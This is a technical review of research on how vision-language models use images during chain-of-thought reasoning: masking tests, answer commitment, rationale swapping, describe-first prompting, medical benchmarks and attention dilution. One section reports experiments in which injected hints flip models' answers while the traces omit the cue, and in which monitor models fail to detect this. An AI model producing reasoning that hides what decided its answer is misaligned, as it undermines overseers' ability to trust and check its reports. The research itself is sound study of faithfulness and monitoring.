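The best evidence that Attentive-CoT makes models use the image comes from a masking test. The researchers took 500 examples that every method answered correctly and covered the region that each question depends on. On CLEVR, confidence in the original answer fell by about 60 points for models trained with Attentive-CoT and by 28 for those trained with standard fine-tuning. On ChartQA, it fell by 44 and 16 points. These differences are large, but partly because standard fine-tuning made models rely less on the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual-dependence score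 on ChartQA was 0.97 before training, 0.60 after standard fine-tuning and 0.83 after Attentive-CoT. On both ChartQA and CLEVR, none of the three larger models scored higher after Attentive-CoT than before training.

### Repaired and broken answers

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, avoid the main weakness of the early-commitment score by also tracking the wrong answers that models settle on. They probed 12 instruction-tuned and 6 reasoning-trained models from the Qwen and InternVL families on math, physics and science questions with pictures. The probability of the correct option rises during traces that end in the right answer and falls during traces that end in a wrong one, while the probability of the wrong option the model eventually chooses stays high or rises. The two kinds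 of trace separate early, and the researchers call this pattern "answer inertia".

Sorting the examples by their final outcome makes some separation inevitable. The step at which a model reaches its final answer and keeps it is more informative. With no limit on the number of steps, the median for InternVL3.5-8B was step 0, before any reasoning, in both its ordinary and thinking modes. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was step 0 when it was right and step 1 when it was wrong.

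In the reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, right answers settled at a median of step 6 and wrong ones at step 1. For this model, at least, early commitment is associated with wrong answers. If it were only a sign of easy questions, the right answers should have settled first.

Cutting the traces short gave similar results. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate as they received more of their own trace, while the accuracy of instruction-tuned models changed little. On ScienceQA, accuracy was high from the start and stayed flat, so the reasoning had little room to improve it.

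Sánchez Villegas and colleagues summarize the effect of reasoning with a quantity called net gain:

net gain = (share of initially wrong answers that reasoning repairs) − (share of initially right answers that reasoning breaks)

Accuracy can fall even when the net gain is positive. Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and reasoning then repairs 6 of the 20 errors but breaks 12 of the 80 right answers. The net gain is the repair rate minus the damage rate, 6/20 − 12/80 = 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15, yet accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. The two rates have different denominators, and a good model has far more right answers to break than errors to repair. If initial accuracy is a, accuracy rises only when the repair rate is more than a/(1 − a) times the damage rate, which is four times the damage rate when a is 80%.

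The researchers computed net gain on versions of MathVerse that move information from the text into the image. The text-dominant version writes the problem out in full beside the diagram, while the vision-only version puts everything in the image. In their discussion, the researchers say instruction-tuned models gain most on the vision-only version, but in their figure caption they describe the gains there as particularly small. The counts for Qwen3-VL-8B, out of 436 problems per row, support the caption.

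| Model and version | Right at first | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Right at the end | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, text-dominant | 272 | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 338 | 0.48 |
| Instruct, vision-only | 153 | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 252 | 0.21 |
| Thinking, text-dominant | 127 | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 307 | 0.56 |
| Thinking, vision-only | 108 | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 254 | 0.35 |

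The discussion is right about this model, though, if the measure is accuracy. The instruct version gains 23 points on vision-only problems and 15 on text-dominant ones. Its net gain is lower on vision-only problems because reasoning changes 31% of its right answers to wrong ones there, compared with 11% on text-dominant problems.

The thinking version has the higher net gain, but without its trace it gets only 29% of the text-dominant problems right, where guessing would give 25%. Even with the trace, it scores lower than the instruct version. Its training seems to have left it unable to answer well without writing first. The higher gain is good evidence that the trace matters for this model, but not that the model reasons better than the instruct version.

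Based on the same counts, "inertia" does not seem a fair description of the instruct version. On text-dominant problems, 126 of its 436 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a large minority of traces changed the answer, though a typical trace may not.

Reasoning can also lead a model to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one and then justify the wrong one. In one MathVerse problem, two lines cross, angle 1 is 50 degrees, and the question asks for angle 2, which is opposite angle 1. The 32-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3-VL picks 50 degrees before it reasons, which is correct. After the first step, which only restates the problem, it favors 130 degrees. The rest of the trace justifies this with the rule that adjacent angles add up to 180 degrees. The rule is valid, but angles 1 and 2 aren't adjacent, and the model never rechecks its assumption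 that they are.

### Answers that emerge during the reasoning

Reasoning can't be just a justification of an early answer if the model had no way of reaching that answer early. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, built such a task. The image shows colored, partly hidden shapes on either side of a divider, and the model has to say which side has more red circles. Without reasoning, the four models they tested, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, were good at the component skills, such as naming the color of a marked object (at least 98%), but averaged only 58.6% on the combined task, where guessing gives 50%.

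The test images came in counterfactual pairs, and a model passed a pair only if it got both images right. On average, the models passed 21.0% of the pairs without reasoning and 61.8% with it. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B got 52% of the images right but passed only 7 of 100 pairs, which means it gave the same answer to both images in 90 pairs. With reasoning, it passed 57. This is direct evidence that reasoning can make an answer depend more on the image.

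The truncation probe is consistent with this result. Before the reasoning began, neither the models' internal states nor a forced answer reliably gave the correct side. Both did so partway through, often well before the model stopped writing. Xu and colleagues used this to train a small detector that ends the reasoning once an answer is ready. On two general benchmarks, it cut the reasoning by 79.1% and 74.5%, and accuracy rose by about 3 points on each. The main exception was Gemma-4-12B, which passed more pairs with reasoning (34%, against 15% without) but lost 3 points of accuracy on single images and reached the length limit in 42% of its runs.

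Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The models moved from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step, and later steps left that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened the traces by up to 55% with negligible loss. A long run of useless steps at the end of a trace therefore does not show that the whole trace was a justification, since the earlier steps may have been useful.

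A model can also commit to a wrong answer partway through its reasoning. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes when it reasons. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint of the trace. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning started (0.285 to 0.268), but the wrong one had overtaken it a quarter of the way through. In these cases, the reasoning changed the answer for the worse. In the other two thirds of the errors, the wrong option took a lasting lead only in the second half.

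A cruder test is to ask for the answer before the explanation. *CausalSpatial* (2026) did this on a benchmark about how objects would move and collide, and found no consistent change in accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models had misread the scene and then described their misreading fluently. That is plausible for their task, but accuracy could also stay similar if explaining first corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong.

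### Detecting a misleading cue from the trace

Even when a reasoning trace affects the answer, it may omit what drove the choice. To test this, researchers add a cue that points to a particular answer, confirm that the cue changes the model's choices, and then check whether the trace mentions it.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue favoring the right answer and one with the cue favoring the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures the cue's influence. The text cues were a hint naming an answer, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a written hint, a thicker box around one object, and a mirrored layout. GPT-4.1 then read the reasoning traces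 from cases where the cue had flipped the answer and judged whether the tested model had cited the cue as a reason.

Instruction-tuned models and models that had learned to reason only by imitating written traces almost never cited the cue. Models trained with reinforcement learning, such as QVQ-72B and Gemini 2.5, cited it much more often. Even they mentioned image cues less than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the left-right layout. The researchers suggest that line thickness, unlike a hint, is not a reasonable thing to cite. Some traces had a different warning sign, an abrupt reversal. In one, the model argued that a door was closer to the foreground than a refrigerator, then concluded that the refrigerator was "indeed closer". These reversals were more common when the cue favored the wrong answer, but they were rarer with image cues, where a warning would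 help most.

Whether a model's reasoning mentions a cue seems to depend more on the type of cue than on the type of model. In a second test, 12 models had to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background sometimes misled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% when the background matched the bird and 64% when it didn't. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that the models cited this coarse visual cue in 41% to 94% of cases, with no clear advantage for reasoning-trained models. On celebrity photographs, where gender is a cue to hair color, 11 models never cited gender and the other cited it in 1% of cases. But gender had little effect there (88% against 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B), so in many of those cases there may have been no shortcut to mention.

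Sánchez Villegas and colleagues ran their hint experiments on vision-only MathVerse problems, where the hint was the only text relevant to the answer. They kept problems that a model usually solved without a hint, then added a false hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. They measured how much each hint raised the probability of choosing the hinted answer, with ten samples per condition. The professor hint had more influence than a user's guess. A hint in a line of debugging output had little effect as text, but it did influence the answers when the researchers put it in the image.

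Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then evaluated the traces in two roles. As a hint monitor, it was given the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. As a grounding monitor, it judged, without being given the hint, whether the reasoning relied on the image. The score combines the monitor's accuracy on influenced answers with its accuracy on the others. A perfect monitor scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.25.

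The hint monitor did better on reasoning-trained models, which often mention the hint, while the grounding monitor did better on instruction-tuned models, because their short traces make contradictions easy to spot. In one such trace, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculates an angle of 55 degrees, writes that this isn't an option, and picks the hinted 90 degrees. The hint monitor missed this because the trace never mentions the hint, but the grounding monitor detected that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

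The grounding monitor misjudged long traces. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter thinking model works through a circle diagram and correctly finds a length of 2√3, option D. The trace then mentions that the professor chose C, and the model answers C. The monitor still classified the answer as based on the image, because nearly all of the text was about the diagram. A careful reader would have caught the switch in the trace, and the monitor's instructions even covered final answers that contradict the observations. GPT-5.4-mini did no better as a grounding monitor when the researchers tried it on one hint and two models. A trace can therefore describe the image accurately throughout and still be a poor guide to what decided the answer.

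### Whether the answer follows the trace or the image

The hint experiments suggest that text easily overrides the picture. In *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa found nearly the opposite, that models often disregard the written reasoning and rely on the image for their final answers. They had two Gemma 3 models write a rationale for each question in GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The models then answered with their own rationale or with one written for a different image and question.

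| Input for the final answer | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 40.00 | 45.34 |
| Image, question, own rationale | 41.08 | 41.76 |
| Image, question, swapped rationale | 41.88 | 41.75 |
| Question and own rationale, no image | 40.15 | 37.87 |
| Question and swapped rationale, no image | 7.40 | 16.21 |

When the image was present, it made almost no difference whether the rationale was about that image or a different one. The rationales did contain useful information, because using the right one mattered a great deal when the image was removed. The larger model lost about 3.6 points with either kind of rationale, so faulty reasoning can't explain the loss. A better explanation is the extra text in the input, or the change in answer style that comes with it.

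Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, and the pattern is less clear in other models. When the rationales were structured lists of objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.69% with its own rationales and 51.76% with swapped ones, so its own rationales evidently hurt its accuracy.

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a way to make the answer use both sources, called rationale-enhanced decoding. The model predicts each answer token twice, once from the image x and question q and once from the rationale r and question. The method multiplies the two distributions:

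p̂(y) ∝ p(y | x, q) × p(y | r, q)^λ

An answer scores well only if it is plausible under both the image-based distribution and the rationale-based distribution, p(y | r, q), and λ sets the weight of the rationale. The formula gives the distribution that exactly maximizes the expected value of log p(y | r, q) minus 1/λ times the divergence from the image-based distribution. In one example, the model is asked where a fire hydrant is. It answers "foreground" directly and "lower-left corner" after ordinary reasoning, although the conclusion of its rationale is that the hydrant is on the grass. The combined prediction is "grass", the expected answer.

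For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GQA, the method raised accuracy from 46.70% with ordinary reasoning to 61.06%, barely above the 60.88% for direct answering. The rationale helped more on MathVista, a set of visual math problems, where accuracy was 70.60% with the method and 64.70% with direct answering. The method also made answers sensitive to the rationale's content, so it helps only if the rationale is right. With structured rationales on GQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.11% when GPT-4 wrote them and 41.74% when they belonged to other images.

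Zhang ran the reverse experiment, keeping the rationale and swapping the image. He used pairs of drawings of overlapping shapes that differ in which shape is in front. Swapping the image shifted Qwen3-VL-32B's answers by 92.8 points when it answered directly, but by only 0.1 points when it answered after a fixed rationale with the concluding sentence removed. In seven other open models, the effect of the image under a fixed rationale was between 2.0 and 8.9 points, so their answers also depended almost entirely on the text.

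The two results can be reconciled. A rationale about someone else's photograph is irrelevant, so a model can ignore it without harm. Zhang's rationales were about the right shapes and supported a particular answer, so the model could follow them. A decisive test would use a trace that is relevant but wrong. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) comes close, using a model that reasons about a scene before choosing where to move. The researchers kept the scene descriptions in the model's traces but changed the conclusions. The decisions worsened almost as much as when the researchers imposed a fixed trace.

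A model that follows its written reasoning to a wrong answer can still have visual evidence for the right one. In the errors that Pan and colleagues studied, the original image still supported the correct option more strongly than the wrong one at the end of the reasoning trace, compared with blank, blurred or unrelated images. Without changing the trace, they shifted some of the model's attention from the answer-related text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote its final answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong. Asking again with the same trace gained 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the full method.

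Stronger models may not need this help. In Zhang's experiments, three frontier proprietary models still answered according to the image when it contradicted their own fixed reasoning.

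## Putting the image into words

When a multimodal model reasons step by step about a picture, it usually begins by writing down what the picture shows, and the rest of its reasoning builds on that description. In describe-then-answer prompting, the user explicitly asks the model to describe the relevant parts of the image before answering.

The description can help because it puts a fact spread over many visual tokens into a few words that every later step can use. Language models have also been trained far more to reason over words than over visual tokens. But a description leaves out most of the picture, possibly including the part needed to answer the question. It can also be wrong, and if the model writes "three cups" when there are four, nothing in the text shows the mistake.

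### Evidence that describing first helps

In an early test, described in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried a strategy they called "Description then Decision" on GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now only of historical interest. They used Winoground, a set of 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "water is on and under a vessel" and "a vessel is on and under water". For the text score, the model gets the images one at a time and must pick the right caption for both. For the image score, it gets the captions one at a time and must pick the right image for both. The group score requires all four choices to be right.

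| Score | Direct | Describe first | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 69.25 | 75.25 | 89.50 |
| Image | 46.25 | 68.75 | 88.50 |
| Group | 39.25 | 58.75 | 85.50 |

The reported 50% improvement is relative, as the group score rose by 19.5 points from 39.25. Most of that gain came from the image score, where the model had to handle two pictures at once. The text score is closer to a test with counterfactual image pairs, because its two questions differ only in the image. It rose by 6 points, or 24 items. This is decent evidence that describing the image first made the answers depend more on it, though the effect is smaller than the 50% figure suggests.

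In the vessel item, for example, the picture shows a cruise ship with a swimming pool on deck. When asked directly, GPT-4V wrongly picked the caption "a vessel is on and under water". When it described the picture first, it mentioned the water in the pool and the sea beneath the ship, and then picked the right caption.

The researchers also had GPT-4V write the description in one turn, with the question in mind, and answer in a second. This raised the text score to 80.00. When text-only GPT-4 answered from the description without the image, it scored 78.75, or five items fewer. The image therefore added very little once GPT-4V had described it.

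Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) went further in *Caption This, Reason That* by removing the images after the model had described them. The images show everyday objects, such as chairs and boats, in one of four corners, and the questions ask what or where an object is, often across several images. The model captioned each image in a separate conversation, then answered the question with the captions in place of the images. The ordinary prompt already suggested step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment compares reasoning from the images with reasoning from the model's own captions. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

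| Task | Images | Images and own captions | Own captions only | True captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an object's position | 33.3 | 58.0 | 73.3 | 99.3 |
| Report an object's category | 74.7 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Hardest combined tasks, position | 29.3 | 36.5 | 46.7 | 61.3 |
| Hardest combined tasks, category | 39.3 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 52.3 |

Random guessing would get 25% of the position questions right, so the model could barely locate an object from the picture, yet it could usually answer from a caption it had written itself. The visual tokens must have contained the information. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model fails to use what it perceives in its reasoning, and that better step-by-step reasoning should be able to fix this. On the position questions and the hardest position tasks, the model did worse with images and captions together than with captions alone,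 possibly because the extra tokens interfere.

This is close to the best possible case for captions, though. The caption prompt listed the eight object categories and the four positions and asked for only those two attributes, which are all the questions concern. Nobody can write such a prompt for an ordinary photograph without knowing the question. Even here, captions lowered the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores by 1 to 11 points on the five groups of category tasks, where it had been doing well from the images, while raising them by 9 to 31 points on the five groups of position tasks.

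### Separate models for describing and reasoning

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) fully separates description from reasoning by assigning them to different models. A multimodal model describes the image, and a text-only language model answers the question from that description. Differences in accuracy reflect the quality of the descriptions when only the first model changes, and the quality of the reasoning when only the second does.

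A description leaves out less of what matters when the model writing it knows what to look for. Qiao and colleagues compared a generic instruction to describe the scene in detail with a specific one that added guidance on what to look for, which the language model wrote after reading the question. When GPT-3.5 reasoned from GPT-4o's descriptions, it answered 48.4% of questions correctly with the generic instruction and 54.5% with the specific one. On questions about fine detail, the gain was 10 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the generic instruction made no noticeable difference.

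A weaker model may leave out the detail even when prompted for it. In one example, the instruction is to describe the length, texture and color of a man's hair. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT describes a coach in a white shirt clapping his hands but does not mention hair. A 34-billion-parameter version describes the hair as short, straight and light brown.

The overall loss in accuracy from putting the image into words can still be small. When GPT-4o both described the image and reasoned over the description, it scored 61% on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions were chosen to require the image, against 61.6% when working normally. Small models even gained from splitting the two steps. LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 33.1% alone and 38.1% when GPT-3.5 reasoned over its descriptions. That gain came from GPT-3.5's better reasoning, so it is not evidence that describing the image helped LLaVA. InternVL-Chat-v1.5,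 a stronger model, fell from 57.1% to 48.3% when GPT-3.5 did the reasoning in its place.

Qiao and colleagues also looked for errors that begin in the description. They gave the same descriptions to four language models and selected the questions where at least three chose the same answer. That shared answer was wrong 29.9% of the time with GPT-4o's descriptions and 56.5% of the time with LLaVA-v1.5-7B's. When several models agree on a wrong answer, the most likely cause is the description they all read, though they may also share language priors.

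### Medical images

The strongest case that describing the image does harm comes from medicine. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Winoground study) attribute the harm to a "medical perception bottleneck". Medical findings are often faint and specialized, so the model struggles to describe them and then reasons from a poor description.

They divide step-by-step answering into three stages. In the first, the encoder and connector turn the scan into visual tokens Z, which join the embedded question E(X) in one sequence:

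H = [Z; E(X)]

In the second stage, the model writes its description, one token c at a time:

P(description | H) = Πᵢ P(cᵢ | H, c₁…cᵢ₋₁)

In the third, it reasons towards an answer, with the description now part of the input:

P(reasoning | H, description) = Πⱼ P(cⱼ | H, description, earlier reasoning tokens)

Direct answering skips the second and third stages and draws the answer from P(answer | X, Z). A faint shadow can then count as weak evidence for a lesion. If the model instead first writes "the lungs are clear", the text omits that uncertainty, and the model may treat the sentence as settled in the third stage.

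H appears in all of the formulas, so in principle the model could consult the scan again at every step and correct its description. The formulas alone therefore don't imply any harm. The bottleneck account also depends on the empirical claim that the model mostly relies on the text in the third stage.

Wu and colleagues compared direct answering with step-by-step prompting on five medical benchmarks, averaging three runs. Lingshu and Hulu-Med are medical models.

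| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.43 | 59.10 | −3.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.17 | 58.19 | −4.98 |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.41 | 61.87 | −8.54 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.42 | 62.09 | −14.33 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.13 | 67.04 | −5.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.47 | 46.22 | −4.25 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 58.41 | 57.02 | −1.39 |

Reasoning lowers the average accuracy of all seven models, and accuracy falls in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception is a gain of 0.08 points. The size of the loss is less certain. More than half of Gemini-3-Flash's loss comes from one benchmark, PMC-VQA, where its accuracy drops from 55.48% to 41.25%. Its average loss on the other four benchmarks is 2.8 points.

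Answer format may also account for part of the losses. Some of the questions are open-ended, and the direct prompt calls for a single word or phrase, which matches the form of short reference answers. The two medical models lose the most, as expected if they were trained to give short medical answers. But Qwen3-VL did better with reasoning on five general benchmarks, so the prompt doesn't worsen the model's answers across the board. Two of those benchmarks, CV-Bench and BLINK, include the kind of spatial questions on which other researchers found losses.

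### What outside help shows about the cause

If poor descriptions cause the losses, better ones should remove them. Wu and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks with boxes around the relevant regions. They added the box coordinates, a description written by an expert-level model, or both to the prompt. The table shows accuracy with neither addition and with both.

| Model | Direct, no help | Direct, both | Reasoning, no help | Reasoning, both |
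|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 84.35 | 66.16 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 85.11 | 68.71 | 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 85.57 | 75.77 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 88.50 | 63.24 | 77.85 |

With both kinds of help, reasoning leads direct answering by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20 points in three of the four models. These are ties, although Wu and colleagues present them as a reversal. Still, the models can answer many more questions correctly by reasoning when someone supplies the visual evidence in words, so a lack of reasoning ability can't have been the main problem on those questions.

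These results don't show that the model's own description caused the errors. The encoder may have failed to capture the finding, and supplied text would fix that first-stage failure just as well. Qwen3-VL also gained 12.4 points when answering directly, without first writing a description, so most of the benefit isn't specific to reasoning. The larger gain with reasoning (18.3 points) may partly reflect a common ceiling. With both kinds of help, the three models that tie score between 84% and 86%, although they started as much as 16 points apart, as one would expect if the supplied text, not the scan, now determined most of the answers.

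An expert description may contain the answer. If the question asks which organ is abnormal and the description names it, the model can answer from the text alone. The boxes are better evidence because they mainly show where to look. With boxes alone, Lingshu gained 7.0 points with reasoning and 2.1 with direct answering, and InternVL3 gained 7.0 and 4.3. This fits the idea that looking in the wrong place harms reasoning more than direct answering, although a box also indicates that there is something to find.

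Hulu-Med doesn't fit the account well. Even with both kinds of help, it scores 10.7 points lower with reasoning than with direct answering. Wu and colleagues suggest that its direct answers rely more on medical language priors. They also found that blurring or removing the images hurts reasoning more than direct answering. A tendency to give short answers would also explain the gap.

Incorrect boxes and descriptions sharply lowered accuracy with reasoning, so the models do act on what the prompt tells them about the image, but not reliably. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), reasoning-trained models received a false caption along with the picture. Most of the right answers came from reasoning traces that never mentioned the caption. In other cases the model accepted the caption completely and described the scene to match it. The model didn't check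 the caption against the picture in either kind of trace. A model's own misreading may be harder to ignore than a supplied caption, because the model can only check it against the same visual tokens that produced it.

### Pictures that are hard to describe

A description can fail because the model misreads the image or because detail is lost when the image is put into words. Kanade and Ganu (2026) blame the second problem in *Do You See Me*, a perceptual benchmark from EACL 2026. They used code to generate 1,758 images with 2,612 questions about basic visual skills, such as counting shapes or matching a figure to its copy. People averaged 95.8%, while the best of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 averaged only about half.

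They argue that step-by-step prompting helps when the picture can be described in words, as with positions in a grid, and hurts when the task depends on overall form. The results come from one model, whose scores with the regular prompt closely match GPT-4o's elsewhere in the paper.

| Task | Regular prompt | "Think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|
| Letters made of small squares | 31.9 | 47.4 |
| Letters, 3D | 22.9 | 32.3 |
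| Positions in a grid | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Positions in a grid, 3D | 31.3 | 38.8 |
| Matching a figure to its copy | 74.1 | 55.2 |
| Matching orientations, 3D | 48.8 | 30.0 |
| Completing a partial shape | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Counting by shape and color, 3D | 95.8 | 79.2 |
| Counting by shape, 3D | 81.7 | 80.0 |

The first seven rows fit the theory. In the figure-matching task, the wrong options differ from the target by a slight rotation or stretch, and a phrase like "a circle above a square" describes them all equally well. But counting red spheres is about as easy to put into words as any visual task, and the model lost almost 17 points on it. The 3D orientation task takes a yes-or-no answer, so 48.8% is already no better than guessing. 30.0% is well below guessing, which suggests missing answers or a strong bias towards yes or no. The researchers capped responses at 200 tokens, which could easily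 cut off a step-by-step answer.

In a second experiment, Kanade and Ganu tried to avoid the limits of ordinary language by asking two models to rewrite each 2D picture as SVG, a code that specifies shapes by their coordinates, and then to answer using only that code. On figure matching, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 33.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 94.4% to 40.7%. But Claude's accuracy on counting by shape and color stayed at 77.8%, and GPT-4o's on counting shapes rose from 12.5% to 29.2%. The experiment used only two images per setting.

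Most of the 2D pictures were originally SVG drawings, so a complete text description of them exists. The loss therefore can't come entirely from the limits of text. The models drew circles as ovals, left out shapes and got rotations wrong, so they either hadn't perceived these details precisely or couldn't write them down. It's hard to tell which from their output.

### Right answers with inadequate descriptions

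A model can also describe an image wrongly and still answer correctly, which may be a sign of a perception shortcut. In a preliminary study of 150 diagram puzzles, Kanade and Ganu read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traces by hand and found perception errors in 29% of the responses with correct answers. They describe a similar case in which GPT-4o misreads a left-pointing arrow as pointing down but still picks the correct box to continue the sequence.

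Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, turned this idea into an automatic measure, the Language Shortcut Rate. Their model writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, receives only the description and the question. If it reaches the right answer, the description counts as adequate. The rate is

LSR = (cases with an inadequate description and a right answer) / (all cases)

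For the 7-billion-parameter version of Vision-SR1, the share of all questions answered correctly but with an inadequate description of the image ranges from 4.2% on VisNumBench, a test of visual number sense, to 13.4% on RealWorldQA, which uses photographs taken from vehicles. Because the denominator includes wrong answers, a model that is rarely right will have a low rate however it gets its answers. On the competition problems in MATH-Vision, the rate is 10.7% and accuracy is 36.2%, so about 30% of the right answers came with an inadequate description.

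Li and colleagues trained the model with a reward for adequate descriptions and report that this lowered the average rate to 9.8%, from 10.1% without the reward. But the seven benchmark figures they list average 8.7% in both cases, so there is no clear reduction for this model. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the listed figures average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it.

A judging model can err in both directions. A useless description can pass because Gemini answers from the question alone or guesses the right option. A description that states the answer also passes, however little it says about the picture. But Gemini may also get the mathematics wrong, and then a good description counts as inadequate, which could be one reason the rates of inadequate descriptions on the math benchmarks are fairly high.

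Even with a perfect judge, the rate wouldn't measure shortcuts, because the model can still answer from visual evidence that it never wrote down. A test in *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) suggests that this matters a good deal for newer models. Five models described 209 picture puzzles before solving them, and GPT-5.2 compared each description with a reference that people had verified. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

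| Model | Right after a correct description | Right after a failed description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

When the three older models failed to describe a puzzle correctly, they usually answered it wrong. Supplying the verified description, which revealed neither the rule nor the answer, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 38.3% to 66.7% on puzzles about continuing a sequence. GPT-4o, which already described the puzzles well, gained only 2 to 6 points in each category. As with the medical descriptions, part of the gain may come simply from having the information as text.

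For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, the quality of the description made almost no difference to the answer. A measure like the Language Shortcut Rate would count the 27 and 28 right answers that came with failed descriptions as likely shortcuts, but language priors alone are unlikely to solve nine in ten of these puzzles. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out that models of this kind may work on the problem in hidden reasoning before they write the description, which would make the description a report to the user rather than a step towards the answer. The judge may also have failed some descriptions wrongly. It failed only 32 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 209 descriptions, and people disagreed with its verdict on about 17 of the 209.

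## Attention to the image as the reasoning grows longer

Once a model has described an image, it may reason from the description instead of the image. Several research groups suspect that multimodal models rely on the image less as they write more. Much of their evidence comes from measuring attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

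Each layer of the network has several attention heads. For every new token, a head assigns a weight to each earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the vectors that stand for those tokens. To find the image's share at generated token t, researchers add up the weights on the visual tokens and average over heads and layers:

sₜ = mean over layers and heads of Σᵢ aₜ,ᵢ, where i runs over the visual tokens

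This share can fall simply because more text has accumulated. A head first computes a raw score for each earlier token, then turns the exponentials of the scores into weights by dividing by their sum. Let I be the image's part of that sum, P the part from the rest of the prompt, and c the average contribution of one generated token. After t generated tokens, the image's share is

sₜ = I / (I + P + c·t)

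With I = 3, P = 7 and c = 0.04, for example, the share falls from 30% to 15% after 250 tokens and to 6% after 1,000. The scores for the image stay the same while the added text increases the denominator. Sinha and colleagues' answer-think ratio has a similar problem with length.

This dilution can still matter, because the image contributes less to the head's output at 6% than at 30%. But the image may be less necessary once the text contains the relevant details. A falling share is therefore a reason to look for a problem, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

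### Longer traces and more hallucination

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning-trained models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On five perception benchmarks, the reasoning-trained models hallucinated more than their base models at both sizes tested (3 and 7 billion parameters).

The reasoning-trained model the researchers examined gave less attention to visual tokens than its base model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the tokens of the user's instruction. Dilution alone can't explain this shift, because the image and the instruction both come before the reasoning, so extra text should shrink their shares in proportion. In one example, the model has to say whether a picture contains a gray wall, and it answers correctly after reasoning of normal length. When the researchers lengthen the reasoning, attention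 moves from the image towards the end of the instruction.

They varied the length in three ways. They capped the number of reasoning tokens, or they stopped the model and added "Wait" to make it continue. The third method, latent state steering, changes the model's internal states S in each layer:

S′ = S + α(S_long − S_short)

S_long and S_short are average states from long and short traces, and α runs from −0.15 to 0.15. A higher α makes the model write more. On both reasoning and perception benchmarks, accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. The best length was longer for the math problems in MathVista than for MMHal, a hallucination test. Leaving the reasoning block empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, so some reasoning helped even with perception, at least in models that had learned to reason before answering.

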